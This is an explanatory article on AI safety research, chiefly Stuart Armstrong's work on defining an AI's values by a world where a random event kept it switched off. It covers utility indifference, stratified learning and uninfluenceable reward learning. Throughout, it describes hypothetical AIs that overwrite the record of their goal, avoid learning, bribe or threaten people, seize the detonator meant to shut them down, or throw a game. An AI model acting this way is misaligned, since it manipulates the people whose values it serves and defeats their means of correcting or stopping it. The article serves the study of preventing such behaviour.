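# Defining human values by worlds where a chance event prevented the AI's influence

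## Why an AI's goal might refer to a world where the AI never ran

Some proposals in AI safety research define an AI's goal by reference to a world in which the AI never ran. The AI's task is to bring about whatever people would have settled on if a very unlikely chance event had stopped the AI at launch. This is meant to keep the AI from tampering with its own goal. An AI that works for whatever people want can make its work easier by changing what they want, but it has no obvious way to change the minds of people in a world where it never ran.

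Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, developed much of this work from 2010 onwards, often in short posts on web forums. Readers need to know a little decision theory and causal theory to follow it.

### Utility, expected utility and causal graphs

The proposals treat the AI as an agent that maximises expected utility. A utility function assigns a number to each way the world could turn out, with higher numbers for outcomes that count as better. An agent rarely knows which outcome an action will bring, so it multiplies the utility of each outcome by that outcome's probability given the action, and adds up the results:

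expected utility of action a = Σ P(w | a) × U(w), summed over all possible worlds w

The agent then takes the action with the largest expected utility. A gamble that yields a utility of 10 with probability 0.2 and 4 with probability 0.8 has an expected utility of 2 + 3.2 = 5.2.

A causal graph is a diagram with a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its effect. Such graphs help to distinguish conditioning from intervention. Conditioning means updating beliefs on the supposition that something happened, which can also change beliefs about its causes. If a graph has an arrow from rain to wet pavement, for example, someone who learns that the pavement is wet should think rain more likely than before. Intervention means setting a variable by hand, which leaves beliefs about its causes unchanged. Someone who wets the pavement with a hose learns nothing about the weather. An agent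 that chooses an action intervenes in this sense, and it can influence only the variables that can be reached from its action by following the arrows.

### Giving an AI its values indirectly

Nobody knows how to write down a utility function that covers everything people care about. An alternative is to describe the function by where it comes from. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* defines the utility of a world as how good a person would judge that world to be after an idealised process of reflection. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this general approach indirect normativity. Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) gives an early version. In its example, a man named Fred chooses between two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. He asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there, but it is in box B. A helper who knows this and gives him box A has not really helped.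 Yudkowsky wanted an AI to help humankind as a good helper would help Fred, by acting on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and "were more the people we wished we were".

The goal depends on facts about people, whether it refers to what they want now or to what they would want on reflection. An AI that interacts with those people can change some of those facts.

### The sheet of paper

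Armstrong's post *Simplified explanation of stratification* contains a small example of the trouble. An AI is to maximise one of two utility functions, u or v, and does not know which. In an hour it will look at a sheet of paper on which people have written the answer. In symbols, its utility W is

W = I_u × u + I_v × v

where I_u equals 1 if the sheet reads "u" when the hour is up and 0 if it does not, and I_v is the reverse. Nothing in this formula cares how the writing got onto the paper. Two arrows lead to the final state of the sheet, one from what people write and one from what the AI does, and if the AI overwrites the sheet, the first arrow no longer matters.

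To illustrate the temptation, suppose that working for u yields 10 units of u and none of v, while working for v yields 4 units of v and none of u. Left alone, people write u with probability 0.2 and v with probability 0.8.

| What the AI does | What the sheet reads after an hour | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Overwrites the sheet with u | u for certain | 10 |
| Overwrites the sheet with v | v for certain | 4 |
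| Waits and obeys | u with probability 0.2, v with probability 0.8 | 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.2 |

So the AI writes "u" and then maximises u. People most likely wanted v, and they get none of it. The AI has broken no rule, because it is maximising exactly the quantity its designers specified.

Making people more likely to write u would not solve this problem. If they write u with probability p, waiting is worth 10p + 4(1 − p) = 4 + 6p, which is less than 10 unless p = 1. Guarding the paper would not solve it either, because the AI gains 0.06 for each percentage point it adds to the chance that people write u, and it can raise that chance in many ways. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) lists some of them for an AI that learns its values by asking questions. The AI could choose whom to ask, question people when they are tired, or ask leading questions. In extreme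 cases, it could bribe or threaten someone, or take over the communication channel and feed itself the answers.

The same incentive can also make an AI avoid learning. Armstrong's example in that paper is an agent that does not know whether it should value cakes or deaths, and gives each possibility a probability of one half. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths. It has already worked out that if it asks, the answer will be "cake", but its values change only when someone actually gives the answer. If it asks, it will bake one cake, worth 1. If it doesn't ask, it will stay evenly split and cause three deaths, worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so it chooses not to ask.

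Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, reproduced this behaviour in a simulation. A robot on a four-by-three grid could walk to a pile of money, worth 10 if its proper career was banking, or to a stethoscope, worth 1 if its proper career was medicine. Each step reduced the reward by 0.1. To learn which career was the proper one, the robot had to visit a parent. In one run, both parents would always have answered "doctor", and the robot learned to visit neither. Until it asked, it received half of each career's reward, so a walk to the money scored 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. Judged by the answer either parent would have given, that walk was worth −0.1 and a walk to the stethoscope 0.9. In another run, the mother would have said "banker" and the father "doctor". The robot went to the mother to get the answer that led to more reward, then went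 back for the money.

An ordinary learning algorithm arrives at the fault in a toy grid, so the fault requires no malice and very little intelligence. The grid can't show how a capable AI would behave among real people.

### Reading the sheet in another world

Armstrong and colleagues explain the remedy with the example of an envelope. If an AI is told to maximise the reward that somebody wrote in an envelope an hour ago, it can only find out what the envelope contains. If it is told to maximise the reward that the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write its own. A third instruction is to maximise the reward that the envelope would have contained in an hour "if we had not turned you on". The AI can still put a message in the envelope, but this doesn't change what people would have put there if the AI had stayed off. A way of learning a goal is uninfluenceable when its result depends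 only on facts that the agent's actions cannot change. The first and third instructions meet this condition, but the second does not.

The words "if we had not turned you on" leave much open, including why nobody turned the AI on. A chance event can supply the reason. Let E be a random event that stops the AI from running or erases its output, and let ε be the probability of E, which the designers choose to be very small. The branching time is the moment when E either happens or doesn't. In a switched-off world, E happened and the AI had no influence after that moment. In the actual world, E did not happen and the AI runs. Everything before the branching time is the two worlds' shared history.

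In the sheet-of-paper example, the remedy is to have the AI work for whatever people would have written if E had kept the AI off. The AI never sees that hypothetical sheet, so it has to infer the contents from what it knows about the people involved. The sheet on the table is also good evidence, as long as nobody has tampered with it. Overwriting it would gain the AI nothing and would spoil the evidence. If the AI concludes that people would have written v, it works for v and produces 4 units, even though u was easier.

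Computing such a goal requires a default policy, a behaviour that stands in for the AI's absence. The default is usually to do nothing, but it can be something else. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, describe a robot that hands out over-18 wristbands at the door of a concert and later earns reward by selling drinks to anyone who wears one. They prove that if its rewards are added together, the robot will give everybody a wristband. They fix this by making the drinks reward depend on whether the customer would have a wristband if the robot had always checked identity cards. Always checking would be a poor policy in practice, since every check annoys somebody, but the robot doesn't have to follow it. It only has to work out what would have happened if it had. In the example of the sheet, Armstrong prefers inaction as the default, and adds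 that one could replace it with some outside process that would have prevented anyone from turning the AI on, as the event E does.

Tying the goal to people at a past date would also prevent the AI from influencing it, but it would fix their views at that date, while people in the switched-off world keep learning and changing their minds after the branching time. *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) uses a purely simulated deliberator, who reflects in a hypothetical setting that exists only as a specification. The switched-off world, by contrast, could really have come about and contains a whole society.

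### Where the idea came from

The chance event was proposed before it was used to define values. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to blow up an AI at the first sign of betrayal. A clever AI would take control of the detonator. Armstrong therefore proposed making the explosion depend on something like a quantum measurement, and adjusting the AI's utility so that it had nothing to gain or lose from the result. To make the adjustment, he grouped worlds with the same history up to the measurement. The idea of pairing an actual world with one where the AI was switched off comes from that step.

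Five years later, Armstrong (2015) gave the event a more general role in *Un-manipulable counterfactuals*. He proposed choosing a random process that the AI cannot manipulate, making the thing one cares about depend on it, and defining "what would have happened" as what follows if the process comes out the other way. Dozens of related posts followed. Armstrong indexed them in *New(ish) AI control ideas*, where he wrote that they shared the theme that anyone who wants something from an AI has to define it and code it, and should not expect to get it as a by-product of some other approach.

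In *Corrigibility through stratified indifference* (August 2016), he objected that his own scheme had the AI treat two worlds as equally good, one in which people changed its goal and one in which they tried to and failed. People whose attempt has just failed when it was almost certain to succeed will probably try again, or panic. He wanted the AI to be indifferent between people choosing u and people choosing v, and the sheet of paper came out of that work. The 2017 paper with O'Rourke compared several of the methods, and the 2020 paper supplied the definition of "uninfluenceable" and a general method for making any goal-learning process uninfluenceable. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) approaches indifference through causal diagrams. The designer draws one diagram for what the agent learns and edits a second one, which the agent uses to plan. Indifference alone is easy to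 achieve this way, since deleting everything the agent values will produce it, but keeping the agent useful is hard.

This history led to two designs. In a goal-reading design, the AI acts for the actual world but takes its goal from what people decide in the switched-off world, as with the sheet of paper. In an event-only design, the AI's utility or reward varies only in worlds where E happened, so nothing it does in the actual world can raise or lower its score. The best-known event-only design is the counterfactual oracle, a question-answering AI that is scored only when a random event erases its answer before anyone reads it.

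### Three assumptions

A goal taken from the switched-off world is only as good as the decisions people make there, so those people have to be enough like us. But they have just seen an event with probability ε. In *Humans get different counterfactuals*, a March 2015 post, Armstrong worried that they would decide all their models of the world were wrong and "go crazy", or treat the failure as an embarrassment and turn the AI on anyway.

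People's decisions must also be free from other AIs' influence, but the event E removes only one AI. A commenter on *Simplified explanation of stratification* sketched a related design and conceded that its agent would count only its own influence on people's conclusions as undesirable. A goal taken from the switched-off world has the same gap. If a rival company's AI starts up a month after the branching time and persuades people to write u, the first AI will pursue u.

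The last assumption is that the AI doesn't influence the history the two worlds share. After the branching time, nothing the AI does can affect the switched-off world. But people may have predicted the AI's behaviour before then and changed their plans in response, and both worlds inherit those changed plans. An AI that took this into account could have a reason to be the sort of system whose predicted behaviour pushes people towards u, even in a world where it never ran.

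## The chance event and the world it picks out

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, suggest running the wire that carries the signal to turn on an AI through an unstable gas. Very rarely, the gas interrupts the signal and the AI stays off. That interruption can serve as the event E. For an AI that answers questions, Armstrong's *AI indifference through utility manipulation* suggests a quantum process with an "infinitesimal chance" of erasing each answer.

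Noise in a wire is a useful chance event for defining values because it has no interesting causes. A power cut, a strike or a change of mind at the company would also keep the AI off, but each of those is a sign of something else about the world in which it happens.

### What the event has to be like

The AI must not be able to affect the probability of E. Armstrong and O'Rourke call an event unriggable if its probability, after any history h, is the same whatever policy the AI follows from then on. For any two policies π and π′,

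P(E | h, π) = P(E | h, π′)

"People write u on the sheet" fails this test, because an AI could make it more likely by bribing people. A coin toss passes unless the AI can influence the coin. Armstrong and O'Rourke add that the calculations have to use the AI's model of the world, even where it differs from the truth. So an AI that believes it can steer the gas will act on that belief, even if it is wrong. When E blocks the launch, timing mostly prevents this problem, because the noise occurs before the AI does anything. An event that erases an answer comes after the AI has begun to act, so the designers have to rely on the physics to keep the event outside the AI's influence.

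E should also be independent of everything that came before it. If h is any history up to the branching time, then P(E | h) = ε, whatever h contains. Bayes' rule, which turns the probability of E given h into the probability of h given E, then yields

P(h | E) = P(E | h) × P(h) / P(E) = ε × P(h) / ε = P(h)

Someone who learns that E happened learns nothing about the past. Up to that moment, the voters, scientists and companies of the switched-off world are what one would have expected anyway. A stock-market crash would be a bad choice for E, because crashes have causes, and a world with a crash probably had a troubled economy beforehand.

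In 2010, Armstrong preferred a quantum measurement to a coin toss, partly because studying the measurement would not change the probability of its result. The one-half that people assign to a coin mostly reflects their ignorance of how somebody threw it, so an AI that studied the throw might arrive at a different number. He was still willing to accept a coin toss in a chaotic environment.

*Counterfactual control incentives*, by Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman, gives an example of what goes wrong without independence. An AI that picks opponents for newcomers to a mobile game finds that when a beginner loses to a stronger player with an expensive weapon, the beginner blames the weapon and buys one. To remove the incentive to arrange such matches, the designers score the AI on what the beginner would have bought with his original opinion of the weapons, everything else being equal. This works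 if the expensive weapon is a flashy sword that handles like the cheap one. It can fail if the weapon is a mace, because a beginner who watches a mace in use also learns how to fight with one, so his skills and opinions change together. The AI never sees a player with the new skills and the old opinions, so its data doesn't show what such a player would buy. It may use skill as a proxy for opinion and keep promoting maces. With more data it might find a few such players, for instance an artist who never noticed which weapon was stronger and bought the mace for its looks. It would then base its plans for all players on the artist. A future random event is not tied to anything in the present in this way.

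Finally, the designers must define E exactly. The AI will sort possible worlds into those where E happened and those where it didn't, and a vague definition could let it sort them in ways nobody intended. Describing an interruption at a given point on a given wire is a hard engineering problem, but far easier than describing human values. Armstrong doubted that people could do all the sorting themselves, since his 2010 scheme also required them to match up worlds with the same history. He thought an AI would be much better at it, but that giving it the job was potentially dangerous because it would be revising its picture of the world at the same time.

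### Why ε can be tiny but not zero

Every time E happens, the designers lose the AI or its answer, so they want E to be rare. They can make it as rare as they like without changing the switched-off world. Suppose people write v in 80% of the worlds where E happens. If ε, the probability of E, is one in a thousand, the probability that E happens and people write v is 0.0008, and dividing by 0.001 gives 0.8. If ε is one in a billion, both numbers shrink by the same factor, so the result is still 0.8.

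The method breaks down when the outcome it conditions on has probability zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives the standard definition of the probability of A given B, P(A and B) / P(B), and sets aside the case where P(B) is zero. An AI whose goal depends on that fraction can't set that case aside. Armstrong gave this problem as his other reason for preferring quantum events. If an AI worked out in advance how a coin would land, one result would have probability zero, and the program would have to divide zero by zero to condition on it.

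Tampering with the AI's beliefs to make it certain that nobody will ever read its answer might get around this, but it creates two problems. If somebody does read the answer, the AI knows that an event it considered impossible has happened, which *AI indifference through utility manipulation* calls "probably not a healthy thing for an AI". The AI might also work out that people make it less effective by manipulating its beliefs, and change those beliefs back.

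Armstrong traces the effects of such a belief over a longer period, using the example of an agent that gives probability zero to the assassination of John F. Kennedy. If the agent is in charge of security in Dallas, it sends the bodyguards home. After the shooting, it decides that the films are fakes, the witnesses are deluded and the body belongs to a double. But no conspirator confesses, and every new document fits the official story. The agent comes to expect this, because such a thorough conspiracy will presumably stay thorough. It may eventually settle on an undetectable miracle as the explanation, and from then on it makes the same predictions as everyone else. The false belief therefore does its damage early and has almost no effect later, which is also a problem for designers who wanted to use it to control the agent.

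A positive ε avoids all this. The AI can know that it is running and that E didn't happen. It only has to reason about a possibility that had a small chance of happening.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* uses no real chance event. In its version of the counterfactual oracle, erasures happen only in the diagram that the AI uses for planning, so users never lose an answer and there is no need to divide by ε. But the method then depends entirely on the diagram, because no real erasure ever happens that people could use to check it.

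### Lewis's miracles and Pearl's surgery

Philosophers have long known that phrases like "if the AI had been off" are ambiguous, because they can describe more than one world. If the laws of nature are deterministic, the actual past guaranteed that the AI would come on, so imagining it off requires changing either the past or the laws. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) describes both options. A backtracking reading keeps the laws and changes the background conditions, so that the AI stayed off because something earlier was different, while a non-backtracking reading keeps the background conditions and changes the laws.

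The philosopher David Lewis defended a non-backtracking view in 1979. He ranked possible worlds by their similarity to ours and asked what happens in the closest ones where the supposition is true. Large, widespread breaches of natural law count most heavily against a world. The next priority is for as long a stretch of history as possible to match ours exactly, even if that requires a small, local breach, which Lewis called a small miracle. The closest world in which the AI stayed off therefore matches ours exactly until just before the launch, when a few electrons in a switch break our laws of nature, after which the laws hold again.

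Lewis left vague how small a small miracle must be. *A Non-Interventionist Approach to Causal Reasoning based on Lewisian Counterfactuals* (2025) defines it precisely for formal models, as a minimal change to the stock of causal rules that makes the supposition true. Lewis also wanted his ranking to explain why later events depend on earlier ones and not the other way round. Elga (2001, online 2022) raises a deeper objection in *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence*, where he argues that the ranking doesn't produce that result for many ordinary irreversible processes.

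The computer scientist Judea Pearl replaced the ranking with equations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains his method with a gas grill:

- gas level = gas connected × gas knob
- flame = gas level × igniter
- meat cooked = flame × meat on

If the gas is connected, the igniter is pressed, the meat is on and the knob is at 3, then the flame is at 3 and the meat comes out well done. To find out what would have happened with a low flame, we replace the equation for the flame with "flame = 1". The meat then comes out rare, but the knob stays at 3, just as wetting the pavement with a hose doesn't change the weather. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* quotes Pearl describing his method as replacing Lewis's "elusive" miracles with "principled minisurgeries".

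For an AI that never started, Lewis's and Pearl's methods give much the same picture, in which the past stays as it was and the consequences run forward from the launch. But Lewis's method needs a measure of similarity between worlds, while Pearl's needs a causal graph with the arrows pointing the right way.

### Four readings of one instruction

Armstrong's *Which counterfactuals should an AI follow?* (2021) compares four ways for an AI to interpret an instruction of this sort. Its example is a murder trial in which RM is accused of killing Tybalt C. A journalist blurts out while testifying that RM took part in a street brawl with the Capulet gang. The judge interrupts to say that this conviction is spent and that the jury must act as if RM had not been in the brawl. Anyone who was in the brawl is almost certainly of bad character, which matters a great deal to the verdict. The question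 is what an obedient juror should now suppose.

On the intervention reading, the juror cuts every arrow that leads into "RM was in the brawl" and sets it to false. But he still remembers the journalist and the judge mentioning the brawl, and he needs some other explanation for that. He might suppose that a conspiracy put them up to it. Since a conspiracy wouldn't need to frame a guilty man, he would then conclude that RM is innocent, which the judge can't have meant him to do.

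Conditioning has the same problem and adds another. Suppose RM has a tattoo that marks him as a member of the Montague gang, and everyone in the gang fought in the brawl. A juror who supposes that RM didn't fight, without cutting any causal arrows, has to conclude that he isn't in the gang and then find another explanation for the tattoo. Maybe someone tattoos people in their sleep. But in a city where that happens, the juror can no longer be confident about who killed Tybalt.

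Cutting the arrows avoids the need for a tattooist to explain the tattoo only if the arrows point the right way. If membership of the gang led RM to the brawl, he is still a member after the cut, and the juror believes that all members fought, that RM is a member and that RM didn't fight. If the brawl was an initiation ceremony, the arrow runs from the brawl to membership, and the tattoo needs explaining again. Both graphs can fit the facts equally well. Armstrong regards this as a general weakness of causal graphs, because most laws of physics work in either direction of time.

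The closest-world reading lets the juror set aside some of what he has seen. He imagines a trial in which nobody mentioned a brawl and RM had no tattoo. He knows this trial didn't take place, but it is unremarkable, and he no longer needs a conspiracy or a tattooist to explain anything. He does need a measure of distance between worlds, which the post does not provide.

Even that isn't enough for a juror who grew up with RM, listened to him plan the brawl and then watched it, because the juror would have to deny half his life. On the closest-model reading, he asks how a juror without his special knowledge would have followed the instruction. Armstrong compares him to a palaeontologist asked to assume that the dinosaurs died out 55 million years ago. Most people can assume this easily, but everything the palaeontologist has studied points to 66 million. Which simpler model to use depends on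 the purpose of the question, which for the juror is a fair trial. One commenter on the post remarked that most of the difficulty is in this last step, since nobody has said how a program would find the common-sense model.

| Reading | What changes | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | The fact itself, with its causes left alone | Odd explanations of its effects; results depend on the arrows |
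| Conditioning | The fact, plus beliefs about its causes and effects | Odd explanations of causes and effects alike |
| Closest world | The fact, plus a few observations that clash with it | Needs a measure of distance |
| Closest model | The model used for reasoning | Needs a choice of model, which depends on the purpose |

An AI that asks what would have happened if it had been off faces the same problem as the juror. It has logs of its own activity and has talked to people. If it keeps all of that evidence while supposing that it never ran, it will also need a conspiracy to explain the evidence. Another commenter suggested giving the question to a subagent that receives only an approved list of observations. Somebody would have to draw up that list for the juror, but the AI can use the shared history as its list. Later observations can still be useful as clues to what the shared history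 was like, but the AI must not treat them as facts about the switched-off world.

### What a random event buys

If E is truly random, much of the disagreement between the readings goes away. In a causal graph, such an event has no arrows leading into it. The probability of a complete state of affairs is a product with one factor per variable, each giving the variable's probability in the light of its direct causes:

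P(E, x₁, …, xₙ) = P(E) × P(x₁ | causes of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | causes of xₙ)

Since E has no causes in the graph, its factor is P(E), or ε. Conditioning on E divides the whole product by ε, which cancels that factor. Intervening to make E happen removes the factor directly. Either way, the same product remains, with E set to "happened" wherever it appears among the causes of another variable, so the two readings give the same probabilities for every variable in the graph.

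Pearl's *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions* (1994, online 2013) gives a more general rule. Setting Z by hand has the same effect on Y as observing Z if Z and Y would be independent with all the arrows leaving Z deleted. E has no incoming arrows, so deleting its outgoing ones leaves it connected to nothing, and the rule applies whatever Y is. Medical researchers rely on the same fact in randomised trials. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a coin flip determines who takes the drug, so education and health insurance no longer affect who takes it. E plays the role of the coin flip, but for a whole world instead of a patient, and the control group has a probability of one in a billion.

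Under deterministic laws, the switched-off world would need either a miracle or a different history. A random event also removes the need for either, because the laws allow both results from the same past.

Noise in a gas may not be random in this strict sense. If the positions and speeds of the molecules determined the result, then a world in which the gas blocked the signal must already have been slightly different from ours. This is harmless as long as the difference is too small to have affected anybody and too complex for the AI to trace. An AI that could trace it would infer facts about the past from E, and the two readings would differ again. They would also differ if the designers had overlooked a common cause of E and other events. For instance, a solar storm might make interference on the wire more likely and also knock out power grids, so a world where E happened would be more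 likely than ours to be short of electricity.

### Noise and saboteurs

Armstrong and Levinstein begin with worlds in which the AI "is never successfully turned on" and then switch to worlds in which something blocked the signal. This change matters a lot, although it looks like a technicality.

Suppose that noise blocks the launch with probability one in a billion, and that saboteurs stop it with probability one in a million. Nothing else can go wrong. Somebody now defines the switched-off world as a world in which the AI did not start. The share of those worlds that contain saboteurs is

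0.000001 / (0.000001 + 0.000000001) ≈ 0.999

In 99.9% of the worlds where the AI was prevented from having influence, an organised group stopped the launch. Those worlds differ from ours well before the launch, because they contain a group with the skill and determination to stop it, and perhaps a public that sympathises with that group. If people in such a world would write u with probability 0.9, and people in a world without such a group would write it with probability 0.2, the AI will conclude that people would have written u with probability of about 0.9. It then works for u, although people in a world like ours would probably have chosen v.

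If E is instead the noise itself, the probability of sabotage given E is still one in a million, because noise is no more common in worlds with saboteurs than in worlds without them. The probability that people write u therefore stays at about 0.2.

Making E rarer, which otherwise costs nothing, makes the careless definition worse:

| Probability that noise blocks the launch | Share of "AI did not start" worlds with saboteurs |
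|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 0.1% |
| One in a million | 50% |
| One in a billion | 99.9% |
| One in a trillion | 99.9999% |

Real launches fail far more often than once in a million, and for more ordinary reasons than sabotage. When a finished AI is never turned on, the most common reason is probably that its owners changed their minds. A goal taken from worlds where "the AI did not start" would then come mostly from people who had decided against having the AI at all.

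"Something blocked the signal" is better but still too loose, since a saboteur could block it. The designers have to specify the random process itself, in its normal condition. If there were a one-in-a-million chance that a saboteur had heated the gas enough to make an interruption certain, then even among worlds where "the gas blocked the signal", 99.9% would be worlds with a saboteur.

The AI could instead use Pearl's surgery, intervening on "the AI is running" to set it to false. It would then learn nothing about sabotage, because the intervention cuts the causal arrow into that variable. Armstrong and Levinstein mention such counterfactual suppositions as an alternative, but use ordinary conditional probability for simplicity. However, the surgery produces a world that would seem strange to the people in it. The signal arrived and the machine was in working order, but nothing happened,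 and engineers who investigated would find no cause. With E, they would find at least a burst of noise, although how people react to something so improbable is also a problem.

### If every branch is real

Quantum theory gives probabilities for the possible results of a measurement, but physicists disagree about what happens to the results that nobody sees. In the many-worlds interpretation, which Hugh Everett proposed in 1957, every result occurs in its own branch of reality, and the branch's weight serves as its probability. If E is a quantum event and Everett was right, the switched-off world exists with weight ε, and the people in it are as real as we are.

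That would give "if the AI had been off" a literal meaning. The phrase would refer to the branches that split from ours at the measurement and in which E happened. Those branches share our history up to the measurement, so nobody has to rank worlds by similarity. The AI's goal would depend on what people in those branches really decide. The AI still couldn't observe their decisions, because the branches no longer detectably affect one another after the measurement. It would have to infer the decisions from the shared history, just as it would if there were only one world, and the calculations would be the same with weights in place of probabilities.

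There would also be a great many such branches, because quantum events continue after E and small differences grow. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine a close election decided by one capricious voter, who backs Alice instead of Bob partly because he had apricots for breakfast instead of biscuits. Some switched-off branches will have President Alice and others President Bob, and people may write u in some and v in others. If there is only one world, the AI faces the same spread as a range of things that might have happened. Either way, "what people would have written" is generally a set of weighted answers.

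The careless definition would still fail under the many-worlds interpretation, because "the AI did not start" also covers branches that split from ours years before the measurement, including some in which saboteurs did organise. If no saboteurs were at work before the branching time, the branches that split off at the measurement have none in their history. But if the earlier branches with saboteurs have a combined weight of one in a million, they outweigh the noise by a thousand to one.

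The downside of the arrangement does look different. If there is only one world, the designers accept a one-in-a-billion risk that everyone will have to do without the AI. If there are many worlds, they make certain that some people will have to, in branches whose combined weight is one billionth. An agent that maximises expected utility calculates the same value in both cases and has no reason to choose differently.

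## Computing the goal from the switched-off world

In a goal-reading design, the AI has to work out what people would have decided in the switched-off world and use the answer to score its actions in the actual world. Armstrong called his first method "stratified learning." The AI sorts possible worlds into groups by what people would have chosen without its interference, and judges an action by a different utility function in each group.

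For the sheet of paper, let D_u mean that people would have written u if the AI had followed its default policy, and let D_v mean that they would have written v. The score of an action a is

score(a) = P(D_u) × E(u | a, D_u) + P(D_v) × E(v | a, D_v)

where E(u | a, D_u) is the amount of u the AI expects from action a in worlds where people would have written u. The AI computes this in five steps:

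1. It supposes that it followed the default policy and estimates how likely people were to write u or v.
2. It takes the worlds where they would have written u and works out what else is probably true there, such as what those people are like.
3. It drops whatever the supposition implied about things its own action can change, including the final wording on the sheet.
4. It predicts what action a would lead to in those worlds, and counts only u.
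5. It does the same for v and adds the two results, using the probabilities from step 1 as weights.

Without step 3, an AI considering whether to overwrite the sheet with v would have to suppose that the sheet ends up with u on it anyway.

With the payoffs from before (10 units of u or 4 of v, and a 20% chance that people would have written u), the scores are:

| What the AI does | Counted as u | Counted as v | Score |
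|---|---|---|---|
| Works for u straight away | 0.2 × 10 = 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Works for v straight away | 0 | 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Finds out what people would have written and works for that | 2 | 3.2 | 5.2 |
| Overwrites the sheet with u and works for u | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Overwriting the sheet with u used to be worth 10 and is now worth 2, the same as working for u without touching the sheet. Overwriting it may even do harm, because if a later version of the AI takes the sheet at face value, it will work for the wrong utility function.

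The AI scores 2 units more by finding out what people would have written than by guessing, and partial evidence also helps. If it has a clue that is right 75% of the time and always follows it, it scores 0.2 × 0.75 × 10 + 0.8 × 0.75 × 4 = 3.9, which is 0.7 more than it would score without a clue.

The method removes the AI's reason to change the answer, but while the AI is uncertain, it still favours the goal that is easier to achieve. In the example, when the clue suggests u, the probability that people would have written u is only 0.15 / 0.35, or about 43%. The AI works for u anyway, because 43% of 10 is more than 57% of 4. How strongly it favours the easier goal depends on how the designers compare a unit of u with a unit of v, and the switched-off world doesn't determine that comparison.

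### The lottery ticket

The formula uses what people would have written, not what ends up on the sheet. Armstrong illustrated why this matters with an AI that buys a lottery ticket and resolves to write u on the sheet if the ticket wins and something else if it loses.

Suppose that the ticket has a one-in-a-million chance of winning, and that the prize would let the AI produce 1,000 units of u instead of 10. A cruder scheme might keep the weights of 0.2 and 0.8 but compute the value of u from the worlds in which the sheet reads u. The ticket has won in all of those worlds, so the AI counts 0.2 × 1,000 = 200 units from u alone. The AI has arranged for u to be evaluated only in worlds where the ticket wins, without making a win any more likely. It could do the same with any other piece of luck.

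Stratified learning closes this loophole. What people would have written under the default policy is independent of the ticket, so the chance of winning stays at one in a million in both groups of worlds. The u part of the score is still about 2.

### Choosing the default

If the default is that the AI does nothing, then to find D_u the AI must suppose that its own program produced an output it does not produce, and nobody is sure how an AI should reason about that. Taking the event E as the default avoids this problem. P(D_u) is then the probability that people write u given E and the shared history, and the AI can calculate it without a theory about what its own program might have done.

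A default policy that would be terrible to carry out can still do little damage. Armstrong's example is a default of taking people apart to learn their preferences. If those preferences would clearly include not being taken apart, the AI will leave people intact and try to deduce what it would have found. A default that distorts the answers is more dangerous. If the default were to question people under threat, the AI would pursue whatever they would say out of fear.

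### Riggable, unriggable and uninfluenceable

Armstrong and colleagues generalised the problem beyond sheets of paper. In their model, an agent takes a fixed number of actions and makes an observation after each one. The complete record of actions and observations is a history h. An environment μ is a rule that gives the probability of each observation, and the agent starts out with a probability for each environment it might be in. A learning process gives every possible reward function R a probability P(R | h) once the history is complete. The average of those reward functions is

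e(h) = Σ P(R | h) × R, summed over all R

If a history leaves the agent evenly undecided between banking and medicine, for example, e(h) is half the banking reward function plus half the medicine reward function.

A learning process is unriggable if the agent can't shift this average by choosing a different policy. For any two policies π and π′, and from any point in the history onwards,

Σ P(h | π) × e(h) = Σ P(h | π′) × e(h)

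where each sum runs over complete histories. Otherwise the process is riggable. The original sheet of paper is riggable, because waiting gives an average of 0.2u + 0.8v and overwriting can give u.

An agent can still manipulate an unriggable learning process. *Uninfluenceable learning agents*, where Armstrong first defined the stronger condition, describes an agent that can wait for a person to confirm which of two reward functions it should use, or pick one at random. If the person is equally likely to choose either, the average reward function is the same both ways. The agent may prefer to pick at random because it can then start work at once, but it would learn nothing about what the person wanted.

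The 2020 paper gives a worse example. An agent is about to play chess, and a coin toss will decide its colour. Normally it gets a reward of 1 if its own side wins, but before the toss it can choose to swap the rewards, so that it gets 1 if its opponent wins. Whether or not it swaps, the reward functions for a white win and a black win each have a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent swaps the rewards and loses on purpose.

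An uninfluenceable process excludes this kind of choice by tying the reward to the environment. There has to be some fixed assignment P(R | μ) of reward functions to environments such that, for every history,

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h), summed over all environments μ

The agent then learns about its goal only by learning which environment it is in.

The robot that asks its parents about a career can fall into any of the three classes, depending on what it believes about them:

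- If the parents always agree, asking either one reveals a fact about the world, and the process is uninfluenceable.
- If each parent is equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor", whatever the other says, the process is unriggable but the robot can influence it. Consider the environment in which the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". A robot that asks the mother becomes certain of banking, so the assignment would have to give that environment the banker's reward. A robot that asks the father becomes certain of medicine, so it would have to give the same environment the doctor's reward. No assignment can do both.
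- If the robot knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, because the robot picks its career by picking a parent.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues also proved a partial converse, that for any unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one with the same average e(h) after every history, given a large enough set of environments. The two processes lead to the same optimal behaviour.

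The reward functions involved make this less reassuring than it sounds. For the robot with independent parents, if both parents would answer "banker", the matching process sets the correct reward to one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's, a goal nobody proposed. The theorem also applies to the chess player, so some uninfluenceable agent throws the game in the same way, in pursuit of an equally strange reward. An uninfluenceable agent can't alter the facts that fix its goal, but the designers still have to choose the right facts.

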